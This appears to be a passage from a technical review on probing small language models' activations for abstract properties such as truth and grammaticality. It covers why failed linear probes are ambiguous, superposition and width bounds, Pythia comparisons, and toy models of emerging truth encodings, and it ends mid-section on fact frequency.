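# Whether small language models encode abstract semantic properties, and how model size affects probing results

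## What a probe measures and what a failed probe can mean

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or a statement is true, from a language model's internal activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to two studies from 2015 that fitted classifiers to word vectors. Researchers have since used probes to map what information neural networks hold at each stage of their computation.

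Probes for abstract properties often fail on small models and succeed on larger ones. This may be because small models lack the property, but a probe can fail for at least six reasons, and several of them are unrelated to whether the model encodes the property.

### From text to vectors

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The length of that list is the model's width. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, the vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two updates. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network (MLP) then transforms the vector at its own position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the vector after layer ℓ as

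h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the vector after the attention update. At any depth, then, the vector equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. A ten-token sentence in a model with 24 layers and a width of 1,024 yields 240 such vectors, each with 1,024 entries. These are the activations. Attention in most language models reaches only backwards, so the vector over the closing full stop is the only one that can draw on the whole sentence.

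### Training and testing a probe

The researcher collects labelled sentences, runs each through the model without changing the model, and records the activation at one chosen layer and token. The researcher then trains the probe on some of these vectors and tests it on the rest. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) typically train a probe on 1,600 sentences and test it on 400 others. They repeat this 100 times with different random draws, then do the same with shuffled labels. They count a probe as successful if its average accuracy is at least five percentage points higher than with shuffled labels and the difference is statistically significant.

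Most of the probes in this literature are linear: they compute a weighted sum of the activation's entries and compare it with a threshold. The simplest is the mass-mean probe, which Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, introduced for true and false statements. Its weights are the difference between the average activation of the true statements, μ₁, and that of the false ones, μ₀:

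θ = μ₁ − μ₀,  p(x) = σ(θ · x)

Here x is an activation from which the researcher has already subtracted the overall average, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. A positive score means "true". A logistic probe has nearly the same form,

p(x) = σ(w · x + b)

but it finds the weights w and the offset b by search, minimising the average of −log(probability given to the correct label).

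The difference between the class averages, θ, can point in a very different direction from the one the logistic search finds. Suppose a model has a width of 2, and truth shifts an activation by 2 to the right while falsehood shifts it by 2 to the left. Suppose also that a long sentence adds (1, 1) to the activation and a short one subtracts it. In a second model, the length signal is three times as strong. The class averages are (2, 0) and (−2, 0) in both models, so θ = (4, 0). The logistic search finds the direction (1, −1), which cancels the effect of length.

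| Statement | Weak length signal | Mass-mean score | Logistic score | Strong length signal | Mass-mean score | Logistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, long | (3, 1) | 12 | 2 | (5, 3) | 20 | 2 |
| True, short | (1, −1) | 4 | 2 | (−1, −3) | −4 | 2 |
| False, long | (−1, 1) | −4 | −2 | (1, 3) | 4 | −2 |
| False, short | (−3, −1) | −12 | −2 | (−5, −3) | −20 | −2 |

When the length signal is weak, both probes classify every example correctly. When it is strong, the mass-mean probe gets two of the four wrong, which is no better than chance, even though a perfect linear probe exists. The failing probe's score also depends on the metric. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. The failing probe ranks three of the four true–false pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75 while its accuracy is 50 percent.

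Marks and Tegmark offer a correction that multiplies θ by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix (a table of how the entries vary together within each class). In the example, this turns θ onto the logistic direction, after a little noise is added to make the matrix invertible. They apply the correction only when the test sentences come from the same dataset as the training sentences. In their experiments, mass-mean probes did worse than logistic probes on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model and about as well on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. The choice of probe can therefore exaggerate an effect of model size by itself.

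A probe's score also has to be compared with a baseline. Belinkov reviews several, including always guessing the most common label and training the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights. Probes trained on these untrained copies often score well above chance, because even a random transformation of the text preserves much of the information in it. A result is negative when the score is no better than the baseline, so it depends partly on which baseline the researcher chose.

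### Present, accessible, used, stated

Papers on probing often slide between four claims about a model and a property.

The weakest claim a successful probe can support is that the information is present, meaning that some function, however complicated, could recover the property from the activation. A powerful enough probe may compute the property itself from an activation that encodes little more than the words, and Barez and colleagues warn that its success might then show only that the property is computable from the activation.

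A stronger claim is that the property is linearly accessible. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the existence of a linear probe whose average error stays below a stated tolerance. The definition applies to one model, one location inside it, one feature and one dataset at a time, and the answer may change if any of these changes. The survey's clearest case is a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello, which Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023. Linear probes for whether each square was "black or white" reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for "mine or yours", relative to the player about to move, reached 99 percent. The first probes did poorly because they targeted the wrong feature, although their results had looked like evidence of a non-linear encoding.

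Testing whether the model also uses the property requires an intervention. Marks and Tegmark added probe directions to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's output shifted, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model fully treated the statements as true. For the 13-billion-parameter model and probes fitted to statements about cities, the mass-mean direction scored 0.77 and the logistic direction 0.13, although the two probes classified the test statements about equally well. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truth probe on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2. They split the activations into thousands of learned features and ranked them by alignment with the probe and, separately, by influence on the model's True/False answer. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing 16 shared features flipped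 the answer on 13 percent of statements, compared with 6 percent for features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe and 1 percent for random features.

A model can also use activations from which a probe recovers little, and this case matters more for interpreting failed probes. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model that counts objects. In its middle layers, probes on the patches containing objects recovered the count poorly, yet transplanting those activations from another image changed the model's answer. This is one vision model on a synthetic task, but it is enough to show that a weak probe score does not rule out a causal role.

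The last claim is that the model can state the property when asked. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that, in three language models, an internal score ranked factual answers better than any measure of the models' outputs did, with an average relative gap of 40 percent. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe recovered the correct answer on 73.9 percent of trials in which the model had just given a wrong one, 37 times the rate of guessing. A small model that answers badly may therefore still encode the distinction. Li and Kim make this point about grammar, arguing that stating a judgment about a sentence takes an ability beyond telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

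A failed linear probe is direct evidence about only one of these claims, linear accessibility. Concluding that the small model does not have the property requires further argument.

### What "small", "abstract" and "size" mean

"Small" has no fixed meaning in this field, so a claim about small models is unclear without a parameter count. The smallest model in Li and Kim's survey has 14 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while the smallest in Marks and Tegmark's study has 7 billion, 500 times as many.

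A property is abstract if no single word or surface pattern reveals it. Truth meets this definition only when the dataset is built carefully. For statements of the form "The city of X is in Y", Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text, so a probe that detected only how probable the text is would look like a truth probe. For the negated statements the correlation is −0.63, because "France" is the most likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the statement false. They therefore test whether a probe trained on one topic and sentence form still works on others.

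Besides having more parameters, a larger model usually has more layers and a greater width, and often different training data. Belinkov notes that the difference in training data confounds many comparisons between models. The usual remedy is the Pythia suite of open models. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained every size on the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens each, and released 154 snapshots of each model from across its training. The original suite has eight sizes; Li and Kim also use a later one with 14 million parameters.

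| Pythia model | Layers | Width | Parameters outside the token tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 19 million |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 85 million |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 302 million |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 806 million |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 1.2 billion |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 2.5 billion |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 6.4 billion |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 11.3 billion |

Some pairs of models help separate the effects of width and depth. The 410M and 1.4B models have the same depth but different widths, while the 1B and 1.4B models have the same width but different depths. Parameter count also changes within each pair, so neither comparison fully isolates width or depth. The models were trained on identical data but not equally thoroughly, since the 70M model saw over 4,000 tokens per parameter and the 12B model about 25.

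### Six causes of a negative result

Early probing papers tended to take a low score as a sign that the information was absent. Belinkov quotes a 2018 paper that says low accuracy "suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". Barez and colleagues now list that inference among the inappropriate uses of probing. The reason is that one working set of weights is enough for success, while failure means only that a particular search found none. The strength of a failure as evidence depends on the search. Logistic regression cannot get stuck in a false optimum, so with plentiful data its failure is good evidence that the information is not linearly accessible at that layer and token in that dataset. A mass-mean probe tries only one direction, so its failure is weaker evidence.

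A probe can fail because the model never computes the property, which is the explanation most readers have in mind. The best evidence for this explanation comes from experiments that first show the probe can succeed. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) examines a model after its weights were converted to only three possible values. A linear probe for the right answers to four-option exam questions reached 26.19 percent accuracy, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The same probe reached 43.76 percent on the original model and had already passed a check on artificial data with a known signal. The paper concludes that the information is substantially absent from the converted model. That seems reasonable, though the probe was linear and covered only the final layer, so some of the information could still be encoded nonlinearly or in an earlier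 layer.

A model may also lack the facts behind the labels. If it has never learned which country Hanoi is in, it has no basis for marking "The city of Hanoi is in Poland" as false, even if it has a general notion of truth. The failure again reflects something the model lacks, but this time it is knowledge of geography rather than the abstract property under test. Marks and Tegmark guard against this by using simple statements that their models very likely get right, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Statements that are easy for a 13-billion-parameter model may still be hard for one with 70 million. Li and Kim test their models directly and include only those that prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones more often than chance.

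A linear probe can fail even when the model encodes the property, because the encoding may be non-linear. If true statements formed a cluster and false ones a ring around it, no straight boundary would separate them. Lee and colleagues collect examples of encodings in real models that are shaped like circles, spirals and nested shells, including a spiral for numbers in Pythia-6.9B. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses probes to predict, before a model starts to answer, whether it will solve a problem. On the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS with extended reasoning, a non-linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.64 for a linear one. With standard decoding, without extended reasoning, the non-linear probe added little or nothing. Small models might be more prone to non-linear encodings if they must store more features than they have dimensions (superposition).

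The remaining causes come from the method, and one is probing the wrong layer or token. Marks and Tegmark chose theirs by swapping activations between a true and a false prompt, one position at a time, and looking for swaps that changed the model's true-or-false answer. For LLaMA-2-13B, they settled on the closing punctuation mark at layer 15. When they used the last word instead, the activations sometimes grouped mainly by that word, so that all statements ending in "China" clustered together. The studies in Lee and colleagues' survey mostly find the clearest linear signals in middle layers. A comparison across model sizes that always uses the final layer, or always layer 6, may therefore probe one model at its best layer and another far from its best.

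A probe can also miss a signal because it was trained on too few examples. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) points out that larger probes need more data and that standard learning theory does not apply directly to probing. A logistic probe has one weight per dimension plus an offset, so it has 513 parameters for Pythia-70M and 5,121 for Pythia-12B. Based on parameter count alone, a shortage of examples should affect the larger model's probe more. It can still be a problem for small models if their signal is fainter, because a faint signal takes more data to distinguish from noise.

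Finally, the dataset may leave a probe little room to beat a simple baseline. If a count of the words in each text already predicts the label almost as well as the full text allows, a probe can do only slightly better at best, whatever the model encodes.

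## What theory says about model width and linear encoding

A language model computes its activations from the text alone, so they cannot hold information about a label that the text lacks. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. Write X for the text, R for its activation and T for the label, such as true or false. The uncertainty about T is its entropy, H(T), which is 1 bit when half the statements are true. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) treats probing as an attempt to estimate the mutual information between label and activation,

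I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for a reader who sees R. Since R is a function of X, the inequality gives

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; X)

If different texts always produce different activations, an activation contains as much information about a property as the text does, because an unlimited probe could work back from the activation to the text. This can be true of a model with 70 million parameters, one with 12 billion, and an untrained copy of either. All of them then match the raw text by this measure, so an unlimited probe cannot show that any model adds information about a property.

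The same mathematics shows why a failed probe is ambiguous. Nobody can compute I(T; R) directly for a real model, so researchers train a probe that assigns probabilities q to the labels, and measure its loss. With p for the true probabilities,

average of −log₂ q(T | R) = H(T | R) + average KL(p ‖ q)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. The researcher observes only the left-hand side. A high loss may come from missing information or from a probe that reads badly. If the text settles the label and every text has its own activation, H(T | R) is zero, and the probe's entire loss comes from bad reading.

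### Limiting the reader

Asking what a model encodes therefore makes sense only relative to a reader with limits. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) builds this into the definition of information. Its motivating case is an encrypted message about an opponent's plans, which has high mutual information with those plans but is of no use to someone who cannot break the code. The paper fixes a family V of allowed predictors, for example all logistic probes, and defines

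H_V(T | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(T | R) that any f in V can reach

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

where H_V(T) is the lowest loss for predictors in V that do not see R. The result, V-information, is in bits. If V contains every possible function, it equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, processing can increase it: as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes, decrypting a text raises the amount of usable information. A layer of a language model can do the same.

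Suppose two entries of an activation are each +1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and the label is "true" when the entries match. The activation determines the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A logistic probe extracts 0 bits, because both classes have the same average, (0, 0), and the probe's loss is lowest when it assigns 50 percent to each label for every input. If the next layer appends the product of the two entries, the same kind of probe can extract the full bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a representation that encodes a label in a highly non-linear form can have high total information and low usable information.

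Theory narrows the choice of V, the family of probes. Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that, under mild conditions, if two models produce identical outputs for every input, their final-layer activations differ only by an invertible affine map (a combination of rotation, stretching, skewing and shifting). A family of probes should not find a property in one of these models and miss it in the other, so the family has to stay the same under any such map. Among families with a fixed number of adjustable weights that combine additively, only the polynomials up to some fixed degree meet this requirement. Linear probes are the degree-1 case, so this is a good argument for using them, but it supports quadratic probes equally well.

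### More features than dimensions

A model with a width of 512 presumably has to represent more than 512 properties of text. Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that networks do this by superposition, storing features along overlapping directions, and that this works because few features are present at once.

Five features in two dimensions are enough to show the drawback of encoding more features than dimensions. In this example, features A, B, C, D and E have directions of length 1, spaced evenly around a circle in that order. A text's activation is the sum of the directions of the features it contains. Reading A means measuring how far the activation extends along A's direction.

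| Features in the text | Reading for A | Is A present? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.31 | Yes |
| A | 1.00 | Yes |
| B and E | 0.62 | No |
| B | 0.31 | No |
| A and C | 0.19 | Yes |
| None | 0.00 | No |
| C | −0.81 | No |

If each text contains at most one feature, any threshold between 0.31 and 1 identifies A perfectly. If texts can contain two, thresholding fails because "B and E" gives a higher reading than "A and C". No other direction or threshold works either. The point midway between "A and C" and "A and D" lies on the line between "none" and "B and E", so a straight boundary cannot separate the texts with A from those without it. The 16 possible texts with at most two features still land on 16 different points, so a non-linear probe can recover every feature exactly.

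The linear probe still performs above chance. With a threshold of 0.8, it misclassifies only "A and C" and "A and D", so it gets 14 of the 16 texts right, while always answering "no" gets 11. Interference of this kind lowers a score gradually, which affects whether it could produce a negative result.

### Storing features and reading them

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, turn this difference into a theory. They write the activation of a text as

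f(z) = Az = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

where m is the number of features, z_i is the value of feature i in the text, and a_i is the direction that stores it. If activations have this form, the features are linearly represented. A linear probe for feature i has its own direction b_i, and its output is

⟨b_i, Az⟩ = z_i⟨b_i, a_i⟩ + Σ_{j≠i} z_j⟨b_i, a_j⟩

The angle brackets denote the weighted sum that a probe computes. The last term is interference from the other features. The features are linearly accessible if each feature has a probe whose output stays within a tolerance ε of that feature's true value on every text with at most k active features. Researchers have often treated representation and access as the same thing.

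Each one needs a different width d. In the bounds below, O(…) means that a width of this order is enough, and Ω(…) means that a width of at least this order is necessary, both up to constant factors.

| Reader | Width that is enough | Width that is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear | O(k log(m/k)) | |
| Linear | O(k² log m) | Ω((k²/log k) log(m/k)) |

The non-linear result comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct signals from few measurements. Its decoder picks the combination of features with the smallest total absolute value among those that could have produced the activation. Garg and colleagues prove the two linear bounds. Doubling the number of features active at once roughly doubles the width needed for non-linear decoding and roughly quadruples it for linear decoding.

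The k² comes from the need to limit interference between features. If two features overlap by at most μ, then k active features can add up to kμ of interference, so μ has to stay below ε/k. Fitting many random directions with overlaps below μ takes a width proportional to 1/μ², which gives k²/ε². The harder half of the proof shows that no other arrangement needs much less width. In a narrow model, any large enough group of features must contain a pair that interferes. A result from graph theory then implies that at least 2k features interfere with some probe. At least k of them shift its output in the same direction, so the probe fails on a text that contains those k.

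The lower bound also holds when features are either present or absent and the probe only has to classify. It still holds if the probe adds an offset and a monotonic activation function, which never reverses the order of scores. A researcher who suspects interference therefore needs a more capable probe than a linear one with a final non-linearity.

The paper also helps explain why mass-mean and logistic probes disagree. The direction that stores a feature, a_i, can differ from the direction that best reads it, b_i, and the paper constructs cases where the two are almost perpendicular. To read the feature, b_i only has to have little overlap with the other features' storage directions. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between class averages, which estimates a_i if the other features are equally common in both classes, whereas logistic regression fits a good b_i. In the earlier example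 with sentence length, the mass-mean probe had found the direction that stored truth, but not one that could read it without interference.

### Widths of 512 and 8,192

Only the upper bound for linear readers comes with explicit constants. Two random directions in d dimensions overlap by more than μ with probability at most 2e^(−dμ²/2), and m features form fewer than m²/2 pairs. Some arrangement without a bad pair must therefore exist as long as m² e^(−dμ²/2) is at most 1. Putting in μ = ε/k, and a tolerance of ½ so that a probe can tell present from absent, gives

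m = e^(d/(16k²))

| Features active at once (k) | Readable features, width 512 | Readable features, width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10²²² |
| 2 | about 3,000 | 4 × 10⁵⁵ |
| 4 | no gain over 512 | 8 × 10¹³ |
| 6 | no gain over 512 | 1.5 million |
| 8 | no gain over 512 | no gain over 8,192 |

"No gain" means that the formula guarantees fewer features than a model could store by giving each its own dimension. The calculation assumes that all features have the same strength and that every probe must be right on every combination of k features. The resulting numbers are certainly achievable, and a trained model might do better. Sixteen times the width supports four times as many simultaneous features (compare k = 1 at 512 with k = 4 at 8,192). Width limits how many features can be present in one text before linear probes make errors, but it hardly limits how many a model can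 have in total.

Real sentences surely express more than eight features, and researchers accept probes that make some mistakes, so an average case is more informative than the worst one. With random directions, each other active feature adds interference of typical size 1/√d, and n of them together add about √(n/d). Treat that sum as normally distributed, let 100 other features be active, and make the probed feature present in half the texts. A linear probe's accuracy is then:

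| Strength of the probed feature relative to the others | Width 512 | Width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87% | over 99.9% |
| One quarter | 61% | 87% |
| One tenth | 54.5% | 67% |

Shuffled labels would give about 50 percent accuracy here, so the faintest feature would fall short of Li and Kim's five-point margin at a width of 512 and easily exceed it at 8,192, even though both models store it at the same strength. This is a calculation about random directions, not a measurement, but it shows that superposition could make probes fail on small models and succeed on large ones. For this to happen, the property must share dimensions with many other features and also be weaker than they are, because a feature of equal strength would remain readable even in the narrow model.

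### Limited capacity and limited probes

A small model's limited capacity and a linear probe's weakness can be parts of the same explanation. Too little width forces features to overlap, and the overlap prevents the probe from reading them cleanly. The model's next layer has the same difficulty, because each of its units also begins with a weighted sum of the activation. If a linear probe cannot read a feature cleanly, the model cannot easily use that feature in a single step either, even if the activation contains all the information.

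This argument is limited because the bounds concern reading all m features at once. A model with 512 dimensions could encode truth alone in one dimension and have all other features share the remaining 511. The theory doesn't predict that abstract properties in particular will have to share dimensions. That presumably depends on how much each property helps to predict the next token, and knowing whether a statement is true may help a small model very little.

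In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) prove that if models assign exactly the same probabilities to the next token, then under suitable conditions several kinds of linear property hold in all of them or in none, even if their widths differ. This is because only part of the final activation affects the prediction, and that part must match across equivalent models up to a linear transformation. Where these conditions hold, a larger model can have one of these properties that a smaller model lacks only if their predictions also differ. Small and large language models do predict differently, so the theorem leaves room for differences between them.

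If narrow models contain features that a linear probe cannot separate, non-linear probes should help more on small models than on large ones. Lee and Kondor's results provide a partial test. On a task about agreement between tokens, a degree-2 probe, which multiplies two weighted sums, improved on linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points of AUROC across Pythia sizes. The gain varied little with model size, so non-linear encoding does not appear specific to small models on this task. Truth or belief might behave differently, because agreement is a relation between tokens and may suit a probe that multiplies two sums at any model size.

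### Geometry organised for prediction

The most direct evidence for an effect of width in trained models comes from *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Xu, ICML 2026), which covers seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and three models from other families. Xu's metric, Subspace PGA, tests whether the pattern of distances between activations at one layer aligns more closely with the subspace used by the unembedding matrix than with random subspaces of the same size. The unembedding matrix converts the final activation into a score for each possible next token.

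In every model, peak alignment was 9 to 24 standard deviations above that of the random subspaces. During training, models with a width of 1,024 or less progressively lost the alignment in their late layers, even as their predictions kept improving, while models with a width of 2,048 or more kept it throughout. In Pythia, the split falls between the 410M and 1B models. Depth probably doesn't explain it, because the 1B model has fewer layers than the 410M model, but parameter count could explain it as well as width does.

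Xu attributes the loss to a trade-off under limited capacity, in which a few dominant directions move away from those the unembedding uses. Removing those dominant directions restored the alignment, so Xu describes the structure as masked rather than destroyed. Similarly, in the superposition argument, the information survives but a simple measurement no longer detects it.

Other geometric measures are less clearly related to model size. Xu notes that spectral metrics, which summarise how activations spread over their dimensions, do not show the split. This is consistent with *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-Training*, which used such metrics and found the same sequence of three training phases in Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measured how closely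 distances between tokens resemble distances on a tree, and found that parameter count alone predicts this weakly. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) examined 108 models and concluded that existing geometric measures mainly reflect training settings such as batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). A threshold between widths of 1,024 and 2,048 may therefore result partly from how Pythia's developers trained it.

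Subspace PGA also uses no semantic labels. It tests whether distances suit next-token prediction, and a layer could lose that alignment while still separating true statements from false ones. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) give a reason to expect such cases. Across five model families, they found that the directions separating concepts in the activations tend to lie where the unembedding varies least, while the differences between tokens' unembedding vectors concentrate where it varies most.

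Distances between activations do not reliably show even how much predictions differ. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) altered the final activations of ten models along the 5 percent of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. These changes moved the output scores less than random changes of the same length, yet on average they changed the predicted probabilities several times as much, because likely next words, such as "cup" and "glass", differ along these directions. Two activations can therefore be close together and lead to different predictions. The effect appeared in every model from Pythia-70M upwards, with no divide at any width, though the experiment covered only the final activations. This text replaced the study's preprint in November and does not mention Subspace PGA.

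The masking that Xu first reported suggests a risk for mass-mean probes, because a dominant direction could distort their results as the strong length signal did. If masking affects semantic properties, these probes should perform worst on models with a width of 1,024 or less, and removing the few dominant directions should restore their performance.

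## Small models trained to test the effects of data and size

Larger published models have often been trained on more text, so when a probe fails on a small one, it is hard to tell whether the model is too small or was trained on too little data. Some researchers therefore train their own small models on data they control.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) studies how truth is encoded in small models trained for the purpose. The simplest model has a single attention layer and no feed-forward network, yet a linear probe can separate true from false statements in its activations.

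### Why tracking truth lowers the loss

Each training example has four tokens, x y x′ y′, made up of two subjects that are each followed by an attribute, for instance "France Paris Italy Rome". Every subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. So if the first statement is false, the second is probably false too. Ravfogel and colleagues call the corresponding claim about natural text, that true statements tend to appear near true ones and false near false, the Truth Co-occurrence Hypothesis.

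Suppose a model has memorised all the correct attributes and has to predict y′, with 512 possible attributes and ρ = 0.99. Its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual next token.

| Model | Loss on true examples | Loss on false examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores whether the first statement is true | 0.014 bits | 15.6 bits | 0.17 bits |
| Takes it into account | 0 bits | 9 bits | 0.09 bits |

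The first model always bets 99 percent on the correct attribute and pays heavily when a random one follows. The second spreads its bet evenly over all 512 attributes after a false statement. The saving is about 0.08 bits. As the number of attributes grows, it approaches

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

which is largest, at 1 bit, when half the examples are true.

### How one layer separates true from false

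Ravfogel and colleagues first analyse a simplified model in which attention averages evenly over the tokens so far. Write e for the direction that marks a token in the input and u for the direction that raises its score as the next token. After training, the layer's updates for a subject x and an attribute y are

W e_x = −α₁ e_x + β₁ u_g(x)

W e_y = α₂ e_g⁻¹(y) − β₂ u_y

where all four coefficients are positive and g⁻¹(y) is the subject to which y belongs. "France" thus subtracts the France direction and adds a prediction of Paris, while "Paris" adds the France direction and subtracts the prediction of Paris. In a true statement the two updates work against each other. In a false one, such as "France Rome", they involve different directions and nothing cancels.

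With all four coefficients set to 1 and some smaller terms for token positions ignored, the updates sum to zero for a true statement and to a vector of length 2 for a false one. The layer adds half of this sum to the activation over y, which already contains the token's own direction and a marker for position 2, each of length 1. The activation's total length is then √2 for a true statement and √3 for a false one. Layer normalisation, which here divides the activation by its length, reduces the position marker from 1 to 0.71 after a true statement and to 0.58 after a false one, so a linear probe can distinguish true statements from false ones using that entry alone.

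Before normalisation, no linear probe can separate true statements from false ones, because the activations for "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" have the same average as those for "France Rome" and "Italy Paris". Detecting a match requires a non-linear step, which normalisation provides. The rescaling also lowers the loss by making the model more confident about y′ after a true statement.

### Memorising first, separating later

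In the main experiments, the model also learns its token vectors and attention pattern. It has one layer, one attention head and a width of 256, and must learn 512 facts. Ravfogel and colleagues trained logistic probes on its activations throughout training, always using equal numbers of true and false examples.

The model memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches and then predicted the correct attribute with near certainty, even after a false statement. The linear probe abruptly began to succeed only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, at about the time the model became less confident after false statements. For the 6,500 or so batches in between, the model had memorised the facts, was wide enough to separate true statements from false ones, and could have improved its predictions by doing so, but the probe would still have failed. That negative result would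 have reflected training time rather than capacity.

The encoding appeared later when the share of true examples, ρ, was higher, but it still emerged at ρ = 0.999, where it saved only about 0.01 bits. When every example was true, it never appeared in the fully trained model. A supporting calculation suggests that this is because training on only true examples pushes attention away from the first statement, which carries no useful information about the second.

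Ravfogel and colleagues also varied the width and the number of facts. The probe succeeded at the second subject in every combination except those with a width of 32. At a width of 256, the layer's four attention matrices hold about 260,000 parameters, roughly one-seventieth of what Pythia-70M has outside its token tables. This result refutes any general argument that models of Pythia-70M's size are too small to separate truth linearly. But it doesn't establish a minimum size, because the failure at a width of 32 applies to one architecture and a fixed amount of training, and a model that has to learn more than one relation may need far more parameters.

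To get closer to ordinary language, they trained transformers with 2, 5 and 9 layers and a width of 256 on sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual claims. They paired the sentences so that both in a pair were true or both were false. The same two phases appeared, and by the end of training the final layer separated true sentences from false ones almost perfectly. They trained each model on only one relation, such as where people work, so the experiment cannot show whether one truth direction would work for several relations.

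"True" in these experiments also means only "the attribute that usually follows this subject". If a falsehood were consistent throughout the training data, nothing in training would lead a model to mark it as false. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained transformers on mathematics problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. When the incorrect solutions followed a coherent rule, even the larger models did not favour the correct ones. Models of every size gave the correct solution between 43.5 and 48.8 percent of the probability, whereas matching the training frequencies would give 50 percent. Krestnikov measured predictions and did not use probes, so the models might still have encoded the difference between correct and incorrect solutions.

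### Signs of the same process in pretrained models

The hypothesis depends on false statements clustering in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues checked this in 2,913 news articles with labels for whether each event happened. About 2.1 percent of events were labeled "certainly false", and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. This is indirect support at best, because an article that correctly reports that a strike was canceled contains an event that did not happen, but no false statement.

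Their test on Llama-3-8B is more convincing. The model gave the correct ending of a sentence a probability 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding a steering vector (a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour) tended to raise the probability again. The vector pointed from the average false statement to the average true one. The hypothesis predicts these results, but a model that only matches the reliability of its context would behave the same way.

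They also followed Pythia-6.9B through training. Each text consisted of four factual statements, and the probe had to classify the first three as all true or all false.

| Training step | Tokens seen | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 2 billion | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 6 billion | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 21 billion | 55% | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 42 billion | 66% | 0.75 |
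| 60,000 | 126 billion | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 88% | 0.83 |

The parameter count is the same in every row, yet the score rises from 0.38, which is below chance, to 0.83. The below-chance score suggests that these estimates are noisy, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports a similar contrast for Llama-3.1-8B, where truth probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights and 1.0 with trained weights. Model size contributes little to a truth probe's score until the model has learned facts through training.

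The phases are much less distinct in Pythia than in the toy model, because memorisation and probe scores rise together. The separation builds up gradually over many layers in Pythia, and Ravfogel and colleagues did not find that normalisation creates it. Pythia therefore probably computes truth in some other way, and they present their circuit as one of several possible mechanisms.

### How often a model meets a fact

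If linear encodings depend on learning facts first, they should depend on how often those facts appear in the training data. Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested this for relations such as country to capital. For each relation, they built a linear map from the activation of the subject ("France") to the activation from which the model predicts the object ("Paris"). They then used the map in reverse to edit the subject's activation and checked whether the model named a different object they had chosen. This test is stricter than a probe because the edit has to change the model's output.

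The quality of the linear encoding correlated at 0.82 with how often subject and object appeared together in the training data. Above a certain frequency, linear encodings formed consistently:

| Model | Co-occurrences of subject and object |
|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 1,097 |
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 1,998 |
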